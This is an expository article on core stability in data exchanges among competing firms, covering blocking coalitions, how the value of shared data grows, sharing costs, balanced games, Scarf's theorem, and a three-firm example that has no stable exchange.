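# Core Stability in Data Exchange Between Competing Firms

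## Data exchange, blocking coalitions and the core

In a data exchange, several organisations use one another's data to train better prediction models, usually without paying for it. Each firm has its own private dataset and prediction task. A retailer with sales records for one region may want to forecast demand in another, where a competitor holds the useful records. A hospital modelling a disease may need data on patients whom only other hospitals have treated. Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2024) give both examples in *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* and leave money out of their model because hospitals and universities can exchange patient or student records that they cannot sell for profit.

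Firms take part voluntarily, so an exchange lasts only if no firm could do better on its own and no group of firms could do better by trading only among themselves. Game theorists call the set of arrangements that meet this condition the core.

### The exchange table

The firms are numbered from 1 to n, and x_ij is the share of firm i's dataset that firm j receives, a number between 0 and 1. If x_12 = 0.4, firm 1 gives firm 2 forty per cent of its data. In the table of these shares, row i lists what firm i gives and column i lists what it receives. In a full exchange every entry is 1. *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses the same row and column order and allows two readings of a fraction: a portion of the records, or the probability of receiving the whole dataset, in which case all the gains are averages.

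A firm's payoff is what it gains from the data in its column, such as more accurate forecasts. More data never lowers this payoff. The firm's utility is its payoff minus what it loses by giving its own data away. In the simplest version of the theory, that loss is zero.

The shares in a firm's row of this table can add up to more than 1, because a firm can give its entire dataset to every other firm at once and still have all of it. Economists call such a good non-rival. In a table of trades in physical goods, the shares in a row could add up to no more than 1. A farmer who gives sixty of his hundred sacks of grain to one neighbour has at most forty for the next. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, note that many firms can use the same medical records or driving data simultaneously, whereas one use exhausts a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's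 time. A firm can still keep others from using its data by encrypting it, and may well hoard the data if it fears being displaced by a better product.

Data is nonrival, meaning that one firm can use it without leaving less for another, even when the firms compete. Close competitors often have the most to offer each other because they serve the same customers and are solving nearly the same prediction problem, so each one's records are directly useful to the other. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with two steel producers, which need the same scarce inputs, so a swap mostly moves those inputs around.

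Non-rivalry also rules out the standard tools for analysing exchange. In a market for goods, prices adjust until demand equals supply. Data has no limited supply to ration, and Akrami and colleagues conclude that such an equilibrium suits data exchange poorly. The closest model without prices is Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf's house-allocation problem, in which each person owns one house and ranks the others. Everyone points at the house they like best, which creates at least one loop of owners. The people in a loop swap houses and leave, and the rest repeat the process. No group can improve on the result by trading among themselves, and kidney-exchange programmes apply the same framework. Unlike a house, however, a dataset can go to every participant, and its value to each firm depends on what other data that firm has already received.

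### What "sharing" means here

In the simplest model, firms exchange copies of their data. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) assume that once a firm has collected its data, it can give any number of others access at no extra cost.

In other models, firms do not exchange raw records directly. In *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), firm i shares data by letting firm j train on it remotely. Firm j receives only gradients, the numbers it uses to adjust its model to reduce errors on i's records. This resembles federated learning, in which many parties train a model without pooling their raw data, but federated learning normally produces one model for everybody, while here each firm improves its own. Akrami and colleagues route the exchange through a trusted central server, which can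 also estimate what any bundle of data would be worth to any firm. The model of Bhaskara and colleagues requires even more trust in the intermediary, a clearinghouse that takes in every firm's dataset and task, retrains the models and sends them back.

In these models, a firm may not pass on data it has received, and the definitions depend on this rule. If firm 2 could forward firm 1's records to firm 3, firm 1 could not withhold them from firm 3 by setting x_13 to zero. A group that left could also take the outsiders' data with it, which would make exclusion a much weaker threat.

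*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) studies how resale affects the bargaining position of the information's original holder. In its example, one seller faces two buyers who each value the information at 1. Without resale, the seller bargains with each buyer separately and gets one half from each. With resale, the first buyer becomes a second seller. A seller who holds out for a higher price then risks losing the sale to the other, while the remaining buyer risks only a short delay, so the price that buyer pays falls towards zero as trading opportunities become more frequent. Each buyer would therefore rather buy second. If the seller sells only the information, the best it can do is designate one buyer who must buy first, and collect one half from that buyer and almost nothing from the other. Ali and colleagues show that the seller can get around this by having buyers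 pay in advance for worthless tokens. In an exchange without money, a firm asks for data in return, and there is little reason to expect resale to weaken its bargaining position any less.

Sending gradients instead of records makes the ban more plausible, since the recipient never has a file to forward. The ban is still an idealisation, because the recipient ends up with a model trained on the other firm's data, and the exchange table doesn't restrict how it uses that model.

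### Blocking coalitions

A coalition is any non-empty group of firms, including a single firm and including all of them. Suppose the current exchange is x. A coalition S blocks x if its members can draw up another table y, with zeros everywhere outside the group, such that

u_i(y) > u_i(x) for every firm i in S,

where u_i is firm i's utility. Members of S stop giving to outsiders and lose everything that outsiders gave them. An exchange is core-stable if no coalition blocks it, and the core is the set of all such exchanges. Among n firms there are 2^n − 1 coalitions to consider: 7 for three firms, 1,023 for ten, more than a million for twenty.

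Papers differ on what firms that leave an agreement may do. Bhaskara and colleagues require each member of a breakaway group to contribute as much value as it receives, the same rule that applies to everyone else. Akrami and colleagues let the group trade on any terms. This allows more deviations and so makes stability harder to achieve. It also seems more realistic, since firms that have just quit an agreement have no obvious reason to keep following its fairness rules.

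The idea of the core is much older than data markets. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition but notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already used the concept. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, disputes this and credits a paper Shapley wrote in 1955. Gillies's version assumed side payments, so members of a coalition could divide their joint gains however they liked. Aumann's version drops that assumption and is therefore the relevant one for firms that cannot pay each other.

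Scarf's *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) describes each coalition by the set of utility levels its members can reach on their own. In an economy with ordinary goods and the usual assumptions, market equilibrium always lies in the core. In other games the core can be empty. For example, if three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, two of them can overturn any division. Scarf proved that the core is non-empty whenever the game is balanced, which roughly means that all the firms together can reach any utilities they could reach by dividing their time among smaller groups. Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) gives a new proof of this theorem, and Song and colleagues rely on Scarf's theorem when they add sharing costs to data exchange.

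### How the core differs from other tests

Suppose three firms lose nothing by sharing their data. Each full dataset is worth 10 to any firm that receives it, and part of a dataset is worth proportionately less. The firms agree on the following exchange.

| | to firm 1 | to firm 2 | to firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 gives** | – | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Firm 2 gives** | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| **Firm 3 gives** | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
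| **Payoff received** | 8 | 8 | 20 |

A firm that leaves by itself drops to zero, so no firm wants to. The exchange is therefore individually rational, meaning that each firm gets at least what it could guarantee itself without help. Because Firm 3 already has everything, no other table makes all three firms strictly better off, so the exchange is also Pareto optimal in the weak sense that the data-exchange papers use.

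Yet firms 1 and 2 block this exchange, because they can leave it, swap their full datasets and get 10 each instead of 8. Individual rationality rules out blocking only by single firms, and Pareto optimality only by all the firms together, so an exchange can satisfy both conditions and still be blocked by a pair. A core-stable exchange has no blocking coalition of any size, so it satisfies both.

Nash equilibrium, the best-known stability concept in game theory, is less suited to this setting. In a Nash equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. A firm here controls only its row, and its payoff depends only on its column. When giving data is free, nothing a firm does alone affects its own payoff, so every possible table is a Nash equilibrium, including the one in which no firm shares anything.

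Tang and colleagues describe the core as stricter than Nash equilibrium because it rules out deviations by groups of every size. This is true if a firm that deviates alone also loses the data it was receiving, but it can be false if the firm can stop giving and keep receiving. Suppose two firms swap datasets worth 10 to the recipient, and giving costs each firm 3. Each ends up with 7, and the swap is core-stable because either firm alone gets nothing and no other exchange gives both of them more. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that withheld its data while the other kept sending would get 10. Core stability presupposes that someone, such as the central server, can make access conditional on contribution. Hakim and colleagues, who use Nash equilibrium, write that condition into the contract by having each pair of firms exchange equal amounts, up to the size of the smaller collection.

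### When everyone shares everything

In the three-firm example, if every firm gives all its data to every other, each gets 20, the most it could get under any table. No coalition can offer its members more, so no group would leave this exchange.

The argument holds for any number of firms and any payoffs that never fall with more data, provided that giving data costs nothing and firms do not care what the others receive. Akrami and colleagues therefore call full exchange trivially core-stable. In this baseline, a stable exchange always exists, can be found without computation, and produces as much value as the data can.

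Other exchanges are also stable, and some of them are bad. A coalition can block only if every member strictly gains, so one indifferent firm can prevent an improvement. Suppose firm 1 receives everything and gives nothing, firm 2 receives only firm 3's data, and firm 3 receives nothing. The payoffs are 20, 10 and 0. Firm 1 cannot do better, so it will not join a blocking coalition. Firm 2 already has firm 3's data, which is the most it could get without firm 1, so it will not join one either. Firm 3 then has nobody to trade with. The exchange is therefore core-stable, although its total payoff is 30, compared with 60 under full exchange, and sharing the remaining data would leave no firm worse off.

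Akrami and colleagues prove a general rule behind such cases. Suppose an arrow runs from firm i to firm j whenever i withholds some of its data from j. If the arrows never form a closed loop, the exchange is core-stable. The proof takes the firms in order, as above. Some firm has no arrow pointing at it, so it already receives all the other firms' data and has no reason to join a coalition. The next firm is missing data only from firms that will not join, so it will not join either, and the same argument applies to each remaining firm.

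One could count a group as blocking when nobody in it loses and at least one member gains. If payoffs always rise with more data, full exchange would then be the only outcome that no group blocks. Requiring every member to gain allows wasteful outcomes, partly because there is no money. If there were, firm 3 could pay firm 1 a little to release its data, but here firm 3 can offer only what firm 1 already has.

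Full exchange is no longer a simple solution once any of the baseline's assumptions is dropped. If firms incur losses by sharing data, those losses may exceed what they gain by receiving it, and Song and colleagues construct a case with three firms in which no core-stable exchange exists. If the firms insist on fairness, full exchange may fail even though it is stable, because some firms contribute far more than they get back. Sharing nothing is perfectly fair, so the difficulty is finding an exchange that is both fair and stable. If the firms compete, one firm's better model can take another's customers, so each firm cares about what its rivals receive as well as what it receives itself. The baseline also assumes that the datasets are fixed and known. Bhaskara and colleagues consider firms that hide data or misstate their tasks, and Hakim and colleagues point out that when firms promise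 to share everything, each has an incentive to let the others collect the data.

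## What shared data is worth and what sharing costs

So far, a full dataset has been worth 10 to whichever firm receives it. A real payoff depends on what the recipient wants to predict and how much data it already has, and how the payoff grows with more data matters as much as its size. Song and colleagues prove that a stable exchange exists when extra data brings diminishing returns and sharing costs rise at a steady or increasing rate. If either condition fails, there may be no stable exchange.

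### Payoffs from reducing error

Estimating an average is the simplest case. Suppose a delivery firm wants to know the mean delay on a road and has n independent measurements. If single delays have variance s², the firm's estimate has variance s²/n, which is the average squared error it should expect. With m more measurements from other firms, the variance falls to s²/(n + m), so the payoff is

s²/n − s²/(n + m).

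Take delays in minutes, with s² = 400 and n = 100.

| Measurements received | Variance of the estimate | Payoff | Gain from the last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | – |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

Each further hundred helps less than the hundred before, and the payoff can never exceed 4, the variance the firm started with. A payoff with this shape is concave, which means that the bundle halfway between any two bundles of data is worth at least the average of the two.

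The same records are worth much less to a firm that already has many. For a firm with 400 measurements, the variance starts at 1, and another 100 measurements lower it only to 0.8. If this firm and the smaller one share all their data with each other, the smaller firm's variance falls by 3.2 and the larger firm's by 0.2.

Bhaskara et al. and Song et al. both use this kind of payoff in simulations on a road network, where each firm is a route and gains only from measurements on roads it shares with other routes. If D is the data received as a multiple of the firm's own, the payoff becomes (s²/n) × (1 − 1/(1 + D)). Song et al. also mention a similar payoff, 1 − 1/(weighted data received), in which each weight reflects how useful a donor's records are to the recipient. They associate it with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a model needs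 to reach a given accuracy. The weighted total must include some of the recipient's own data, because otherwise the formula divides by zero for a firm that receives nothing.

The variance formula holds only if a partner's records come from the same population as the recipient's. Suppose the partner's vans run at busier hours, so its delays are 4 minutes longer on average. If the recipient pools 100 of these measurements with 100 of its own, the variance falls from 4 to 2, but the estimate shifts by 2 minutes, which adds 4 to the expected squared error. The total is 6, compared with 4 if the recipient uses only its own data. If the difference in delays were 2 minutes, the total would be 3, and pooling would help. A firm can correct for the difference once it knows about it.

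In classification problems, the value of data can take other forms. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, start with random discovery, in which a firm earns a reward every time anyone samples a case relevant to that firm, even one already seen. Firm i's payoff is linear. It is the sum, over all firms j, of W_ij × θ_j, where θ_j is the number of samples from firm j and W_ij measures how far the two firms' populations overlap. If 80 per cent of firm 1's customers are urban and 80 per cent of firm 2's are rural, then each sample from firm 2 is worth W_12 = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 to firm 1, while each of firm 1's own samples is worth 0.68 to it.

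In the random coverage model, each case has a positive or negative label that a firm can learn only by observing the case, and seeing the same case again adds nothing. The best classifier therefore labels observed cases correctly and guesses the rest. With ten equally common cases and m samples, its expected accuracy is 1 − ½ × 0.9^m. This rises from 50 per cent with no data to 83 per cent after ten samples, 94 per cent after twenty and 98 per cent after thirty.

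Real cases usually resemble one another, so seeing one helps a model label others. Blum and colleagues model this with a general PAC payoff, the expected accuracy of a classifier that fits all the data seen. Song and colleagues count PAC learning among the concave cases. The textbook bounds on error shrink more slowly as data grows, but actual accuracy can change less smoothly than the bounds.

### Thresholds

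A payoff has a threshold if extra data is worthless until the total reaches some level. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives an example with n equally likely cases whose labels are unrelated. A firm that needs an error rate below 1/n has to see every case, since one unseen case is enough to miss the target. With ten cases, seeing them all takes about 29 random draws on average. Seeing just nine is worth nothing to a firm that values only meeting the target.

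Partners can greatly shorten the search. Suppose 98 per cent of Alice's draws are case A and the rest are case B, while Bob's are the reverse. If each contributes one draw, there is about a 96 per cent chance that they will have both cases between them. Alice alone would need about fifty draws, on average, to see case B.

In some of Song and colleagues' counterexamples, a dataset is worth nothing until the recipient has nearly all of it, and then the payoff climbs steeply to its full value. That exact shape is artificial, but milder thresholds are easy to find. For example, if a hospital is allowed to use a diagnostic model only once it reaches a required accuracy, the payoff from data has a threshold even if the model improves smoothly as data is added.

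If a fraction of a dataset means the probability of receiving all of it, the threshold in any one donor's data disappears, since a 50 per cent chance of something worth 10 is worth 5 on average. This works only if firms care about averages, which Bhaskara and colleagues justify by assuming that the same firms trade many times. It does not remove thresholds that depend on several donors at once.

### Substitutes and complements

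Two datasets are substitutes for a recipient if having one lowers the extra value of the other, and complements if having one raises it.

| Datasets received | Duplicates | Unrelated | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| **What B adds to A** | 0 | 5 | 10 |

For the general definition, write u(S) for the payoff from the full datasets of a group of donors S. The payoff is submodular if, for every larger group T that contains S and every donor q outside T,

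u(T with q) − u(T) ≤ u(S with q) − u(S).

A firm's payoff is submodular if a new dataset adds less value the more data the firm already has, and supermodular if it adds more. Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, extend both definitions to fractions of datasets. Their examples of substitutes, the submodular case, include noisy sensors that measure the same temperatures and hospitals with overlapping patients. Their examples of complements, the supermodular case, include tissue images and genomic markers, and different companies' records about the same users.

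These interactions make it hard to say what any one donor contributed. In an example from Bhaskara and colleagues, many firms hold identical datasets and one holds something unique. The first copy of the common dataset gives the recipient half of the possible payoff, the unique dataset gives the other half, and the remaining copies add nothing. Any rule for dividing credit, such as the Shapley shares used in fair exchange, must specify how the holders of the copies split their half.

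The extreme form of complementarity is the Leontief payoff, in which the scarcest input determines the result. A lender that needs both incomes and repayment histories for the same applicants might have a payoff of 10 × min(share of incomes, share of histories). Its payoff is 0 if it has all of one and none of the other, and 5 if it has half of each.

Tang and colleagues use this form in a simulation with Californian housing data. They divide eight features into three groups, so that some firms hold incomes and house ages while others hold locations, and set each firm's accuracy to the smallest of three weighted totals. Firms in the same group hold different rows of the same features, so they are substitutes, while firms in different groups are complements. Tang and colleagues estimated the weights from the data but assumed the minimum form, which gives zero accuracy to a model with no location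 data, even though such a model can still predict house prices to some extent. The formula also ignores whether the features cover the same districts. If one firm sends incomes for half the districts and another sends locations for the other half, the minimum is one half, although no district has both.

Complementary data can still have a concave payoff. The Leontief payoff is both concave and supermodular, so it meets the condition for stability. If the lender's payoff were instead 10 times the product of the two shares, the data would still be complementary, but the payoff would not be concave, because half of each dataset would be worth 2.5, less than half the value of both in full. Complementarity alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a stable exchange must exist.

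### How accuracy grows with data in practice

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples. If the error always falls as data accumulates, but more and more slowly, the payoff from data is increasing and concave. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested whether error behaves this way in *LCDB 1.1*, using more than twenty standard learning methods on 72 curated classification datasets, all tabular, like the data firms keep in spreadsheets and databases.

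About 14 per cent of the curves broke at least one of the two conditions. In 11 per cent, error rose significantly somewhere as data grew, and 10 per cent showed a significant departure from diminishing returns. Some of these could be false alarms, at most 5 per cent of all curves by the researchers' own reckoning. The rate varied enormously by method:

| Learning method | Curves that broke a condition |
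|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Some neural networks improved abruptly after a long stretch of little progress. Standardising the inputs removed most of the neural networks' irregularities, but rescaling made little difference to most other methods.

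This is mostly reassuring for firms exchanging tabular data, because they can choose tree-based methods, which behave well. A firm can also test its model on held-out cases and discard data that makes it worse, which protects the assumption that payoffs never fall. But discarding data does not restore concavity. If the error stalls and then drops, the payoff stays flat and then rises, which again creates a threshold.

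Exchange is also a harder case than the one in this study, where each curve adds random examples from a single dataset. A partner's records describe other customers and may use other definitions. The 2020 scaling-law measurements by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which Song and colleagues cite as evidence for neural networks, have the same limitation. Yan and colleagues add that scaling-law studies measure far fewer points along each curve. Sparse points can hide bumps. An earlier version of Yan and colleagues' database, with a quarter of the resolution, showed irregularities in only 8 per cent of curves.

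### What it costs to give data

There is much less evidence on sharing costs. Song and colleagues put these costs at the centre of their model but assume them. In their road simulation, a firm incurs a fixed cost for each measurement it gives to each recipient, so the total cost is linear.

A linear cost suits work that repeats for every record, such as removing names from medical notes. But a hospital only needs to clean each record once, no matter how many partners receive it, so counting the full cost for each recipient overstates that part. The risk of a leak, however, grows with the number of recipients.

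The cost of sharing is convex when a firm shares its cheapest records first. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records. It can release 600 of them at a cost of 1 each. Another 300 need extra checks and cost 3 each. The last 100 cost 10 each because they concern rare conditions that could identify the patient. Sharing 60 per cent of the data costs 600, sharing 90 per cent costs 1,500, and sharing everything costs 2,500.

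This argument may fail because the records that are most costly to share may also be the most useful. If the partner wants the rare conditions, the first 60 per cent of the records is worth little to it and the last 10 per cent is worth a lot. Sharing the least costly records first makes the hospital's cost convex, but the partner's payoff is then not concave. Selecting records at random avoids this problem but makes the hospital's expected cost linear.

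When set-up accounts for most of the cost of sharing, the cost is concave. Say the contract and the secure connection cost 5,000 and each record then costs 1. Sharing 500 records costs 5,500 and sharing 1,000 costs 6,000, so holding back half the data saves little. In one of their examples without a stable exchange, Song and colleagues use a continuous version of this cost, which rises steeply over the first small fraction of the data and then stays flat. This shape seems the most realistic for firms that have never exchanged data, since the lawyers and engineers have much the same work to do whether the firm shares a tenth of its data or all of it. Once the firm has paid for set-up, the cost of sharing more may well be linear or convex.

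### Losses through a rival's better model

All these costs depend only on what a firm gives away. A firm that competes with the recipient may also lose sales because the shared data improves the recipient's model.

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models a sale in which a customer first chooses a firm to visit and then decides whether to buy. A firm's precision P is the chance that a visitor buys, and it rises with the amount of data the firm holds. The firm's market share is P^r divided by the sum of P^r over all firms, where r measures how strongly customers react to quality. An extra term in the denominator can stand for firms outside the arrangement. Profit is market share times precision.

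Let r = 1, and suppose firm A has a precision of 0.8 and firm B 0.6. Firm A gets 57 per cent of customers and a profit of 0.457. The firms then swap all their data, and both reach a precision of 0.9. Each now has half the market and a profit of 0.45, so firm A earns slightly less than before even though its model is better.

Firm A can lose profit even if it exchanges no data. If firm B reaches 0.9 with data from a company outside the market, firm A's share falls to 47 per cent and its profit to 0.376. Economists call this kind of effect on a non-participant an externality. A sharing cost that depends only on firm A's own row of the exchange table cannot represent it. Song and colleagues mention fear of losing a competitive edge as a reason firms hold back, but leave externalities for future work.

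Whether better accuracy earns a firm money depends on the market. Tang and colleagues define utility as market share alone, so two identical firms that improve equally gain nothing. In Colin-Mourre and colleagues' formula, two firms that both raise their accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 each increase their profit from 0.3 to 0.45, because more of their visitors buy. This formula fits a travel site whose better recommendations lead to bookings that nobody would otherwise have made, but it fits less well when every customer would buy from some firm anyway.

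Neither paper includes data on what firms earned from exchanging data. Colin-Mourre and colleagues calculate profits from their formula, even in their test on Expedia hotel searches, where the precision curves are not quite concave. A better prediction also increases profit only if it changes a decision. If a retailer orders by the truckload and one truck holds 500 boxes, it gains nothing from learning that demand will be 420 boxes rather than 410.

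### Judging data before training on it

A firm deciding whether to join an exchange needs to know its payoff from data it has not yet used, but it usually cannot. Inspecting the data closely enough to judge its value may already give the firm much of the benefit. Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962.

The firm could ask for a sample, train on it and extrapolate the learning curve. This works best when the curve is smooth. Yan and colleagues fitted standard formulas to their curves and found that the typical squared error was more than ten times larger both for curves that sometimes got worse with more data and for curves without diminishing returns. They measured this error on the points used for fitting, and predicting beyond a sample is harder. The firm also learns little from a sample about how the data will combine with what other donors send, and a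 dataset that looks excellent alone may duplicate one that is already on its way.

Akrami et al. and Bhaskara et al. leave the trusted intermediary to test what shared data is worth. With ten firms, it would have to test 2^9 = 512 combinations of full datasets for each recipient, or 5,120 in all, not counting combinations that include partial datasets. The firms must also give the intermediary access to their data before they know whether an exchange is worthwhile. The intermediary can measure accuracy, but it must rely on each firm to report the monetary value of that accuracy.

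Colin-Mourre and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every firm has the same precision curve, that all firms know it, and that it depends only on the number of records. A firm can then value records by counting them. But under these assumptions, a thousand records on customers much like the recipient's own are worth as much as a thousand from a region where the recipient has no data.

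## When a stable exchange exists if sharing is costly

When sharing is costly, full exchange may no longer be stable, and there may be no stable exchange at all. Song and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a stable exchange exists, for any number of firms, if every firm's payoff is concave and its sharing cost is convex. Under these conditions, the result holds even if extra data sometimes makes a firm's model worse.

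With only two firms, a stable exchange exists almost regardless of the shapes of the curves. Among the exchanges that give neither firm negative utility, the one with the highest total utility is stable. Neither firm gains by leaving alone, and no other exchange is better for both, since its total would be higher. This argument fails with three firms because a firm can leave one partner for another.

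### Averaging the exchanges of smaller groups

The proof shows that data exchange is then a balanced game, so Scarf's theorem applies. A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition can be given a weight so that, for every firm, the weights of its coalitions add up to 1. A weight can be thought of as the share of a year that a coalition spends working together. With three firms, the three pairs form a balanced collection if each has weight one half, because each firm then spends half the year with each partner. Shapley gives an example with four players, in which {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} have weight one third and {2, 3, 4} has weight two thirds. If all the weights are 1, the coalitions divide the firms into separate groups.

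The game is balanced if, for any target utilities assigned to the firms, all the firms together can meet everyone's target whenever each coalition in a balanced collection can meet its own members' targets. When three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, the game is not balanced, because any two of them can take half each but all three cannot.

Data exchange passes the test when payoffs are concave and costs convex. Suppose each pair among three firms has an exchange that meets both members' targets. To build a table for all three, halve every entry in the three pairs' tables and put them together. Firm 1 now gives firm 2 half of what it would have given in their pair, and gives firm 3 half of what it would have given in theirs. For any balanced collection, with weight δ_S on coalition S and x^S as that coalition's exchange, the combined table is

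x_ij = the sum of δ_S × x^S_ij over all coalitions S that contain both i and j.

No entry exceeds 1, because the weights on firm i's coalitions add up to 1. For the same reason, firm i's row and column are weighted averages of its rows and columns in those coalitions. A concave payoff from an average bundle is at least the average payoff, and a convex cost of an average bundle is at most the average cost. Therefore

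u_i(x) ≥ the sum of δ_S × u_i(x^S) over all coalitions S that contain i,

and the right-hand side is at least firm i's target. Coalitions without firm i drop out of the sum because its utility depends only on its own row and column. If firm i lost customers when other firms exchanged data, those coalitions would matter too and the inequality would no longer follow.

For example, suppose a full dataset is worth 6 to any recipient, half a dataset is worth 3, and the values of different datasets add up. Giving a fraction x of its data to one partner costs a firm 4x², so giving all of it costs 4 and giving half costs 1. Two firms that swap everything each gain 6 − 4 = 2. In the averaged exchange, each firm receives half a dataset from each of two partners, worth 6 in total, and gives half of its own to each, at a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. Its net gain is 4, twice what it gets in a pair. If the cost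 were linear, at 4x, its net gain would be 2, the same as in a pair.

Suppose instead that serving a partner costs 4 however little data the firm sends. The averaged exchange then costs each firm 8 and brings in only 6. These three firms can still each gain 12 − 8 = 4 by exchanging everything. So when the averaging step fails, the core may still be nonempty, but this is no longer guaranteed.

Shapley used the same averaging argument in 1972 for markets in ordinary goods, but he only needed utilities to be quasi-concave, meaning that the average of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. This is enough because every coalition already meets its members' targets. The weaker condition rarely helps with data exchange, though, because subtracting a cost can make a quasi-concave payoff lose that property. Suppose a partner's data is worth nothing to a firm until the firm has 90 per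 cent of it, after which the value climbs to 1, and giving all its own data costs the firm 0.2. The value is quasi-concave before the cost is subtracted. Afterwards, the firm gets 0.8 from a full swap, 0 from no swap and −0.1 from swapping halves, which is worse than either.

### From balance to stability

The averaged exchange is stable only if the targets are high enough that no coalition could exceed them for all its members, yet low enough that all the firms together can meet them. *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core* (Shapley and Vohra, 1991) gives a short proof that such targets exist.

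The proof fixes the ratios between the firms' targets and raises all the targets together until no coalition can give every member more than its target. Some coalitions can still just meet the targets. If certain firms appear too heavily among these coalitions, the proof changes the ratios in those firms' favour and repeats the process. By a fixed-point theorem, some set of ratios needs no further change. At those ratios, the coalitions that can just meet the targets form a balanced collection, so by the averaging argument all the firms together can meet the targets too. Since no coalition can beat these targets, the resulting exchange is core-stable.

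Scarf's theorem also requires that firms can always settle for less. In data exchange this needs proof, because taking data away from a firm that is above its target also reduces the donor's costs, which may push the donor above its own target. Song and colleagues repeat the trimming, firm by firm, and prove that it brings every firm arbitrarily close to its target in a finite number of steps.

In his original proof, Scarf replaced the continuous range of possible utilities with a finite list and searched it step by step. Song and colleagues turn this search into an algorithm, although they also prove that finding a stable exchange is hard in general.

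### Three firms with no stable exchange

In Song and colleagues' three-firm counterexample, each firm's preferred partner would rather swap with the third firm. Firm 1 values firm 2's full dataset at 0.5 and firm 3's at 0.75, but giving its own data costs it 0.25 if the recipient is firm 2 and 0.625 if it is firm 3. It therefore nets 0.25 from a swap with firm 2 and 0.125 from a swap with firm 3. Firm 2 nets 0.25 with firm 3 and 0.125 with firm 1, and firm 3 nets 0.25 with firm 1 and 0.125 with firm 2.

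In this example, a dataset is worth nothing until the recipient has nearly all of it, so partial sharing is pointless. A firm that gives nearly all its data to both partners incurs a cost far above anything it could gain, so each firm gives its data to at most one partner. No firm will give without receiving, since it could leave the exchange and get a payoff of zero instead. The only possibilities left are no sharing, a swap between two firms, and a loop in which each of the three gives to the next.

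| Exchange | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Who blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Firms 1 and 2, who get 0.25 and 0.125 |
| 1 and 2 swap | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | Firms 2 and 3, who get 0.25 and 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 swap | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Firms 3 and 1, who get 0.25 and 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 swap | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | Firms 1 and 2, who get 0.25 and 0.125 |
| 1 gives to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 | Firm 3, who gets 0 alone |
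| 1 gives to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Firm 1, who gets 0 alone |

Every swap between two firms is unstable because the third firm can offer one of the partners a better deal. The loops include all three firms, so no firm is left out to make such an offer, but each loop leaves one firm with a loss. In the first loop, firm 3 receives firm 2's data, as in their swap, but gives its own data to firm 1 instead of firm 2. This costs it 0.25 more and turns its gain of 0.125 into a loss of 0.125. In the second loop, firm 1 receives firm 2's data, which is worth 0.5 to it, but giving its own data to firm 3 costs it 0.625.

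The game is not balanced. Any pair can give both its members at least 0.125, but no exchange gives all three that much.

Song and colleagues point out that every member of each blocking coalition gains at least 0.125, minus an arbitrarily small amount. The approximate core is therefore also empty if it ignores only gains of up to, say, 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.125, the swap between firms 1 and 2 would count as stable, but that tolerance is half of the most any firm earns from a swap.

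### Why the firms cannot compromise

Suppose payoffs were linear, so that half a dataset brought half the benefit, and costs became prohibitive only when a firm gave away more than one full dataset in total. Each firm could then give half its data to each of the others, and each would get half of 0.25 plus half of 0.125, or 0.1875. In each full swap between two firms, one partner gets only 0.125, so no two firms would both prefer a swap. All three firms might still prefer some other exchange to equal halves, but the theorem now applies, so a stable exchange exists.

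Either obstacle alone blocks this compromise. Song and colleagues give two versions of the example, and neither has a stable exchange. The first has the convex cost just described and threshold payoffs, so half-shares are worthless. The second has linear payoffs and concave costs. In that version, a firm incurs almost the full cost of serving a partner as soon as it sends a tiny amount of data, and sending more than that to both partners is prohibitively costly. The guarantee therefore needs both concave payoffs and convex costs.

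A lottery can avoid both obstacles. If the firms toss a coin to choose between the two loops, each gets 0.1875 on average. Each firm still sends a complete dataset to a single partner, so neither the threshold nor the cost of a second partner matters. In this example, choosing recipients at random makes average payoffs and costs linear, and a stable lottery exists. But the loser of the coin toss ends up with −0.125 and would rather leave, so the firms must commit before the toss. Alternating between the loops over a long series of exchanges might achieve the same thing, provided a firm can't leave right after the loop that favors it.

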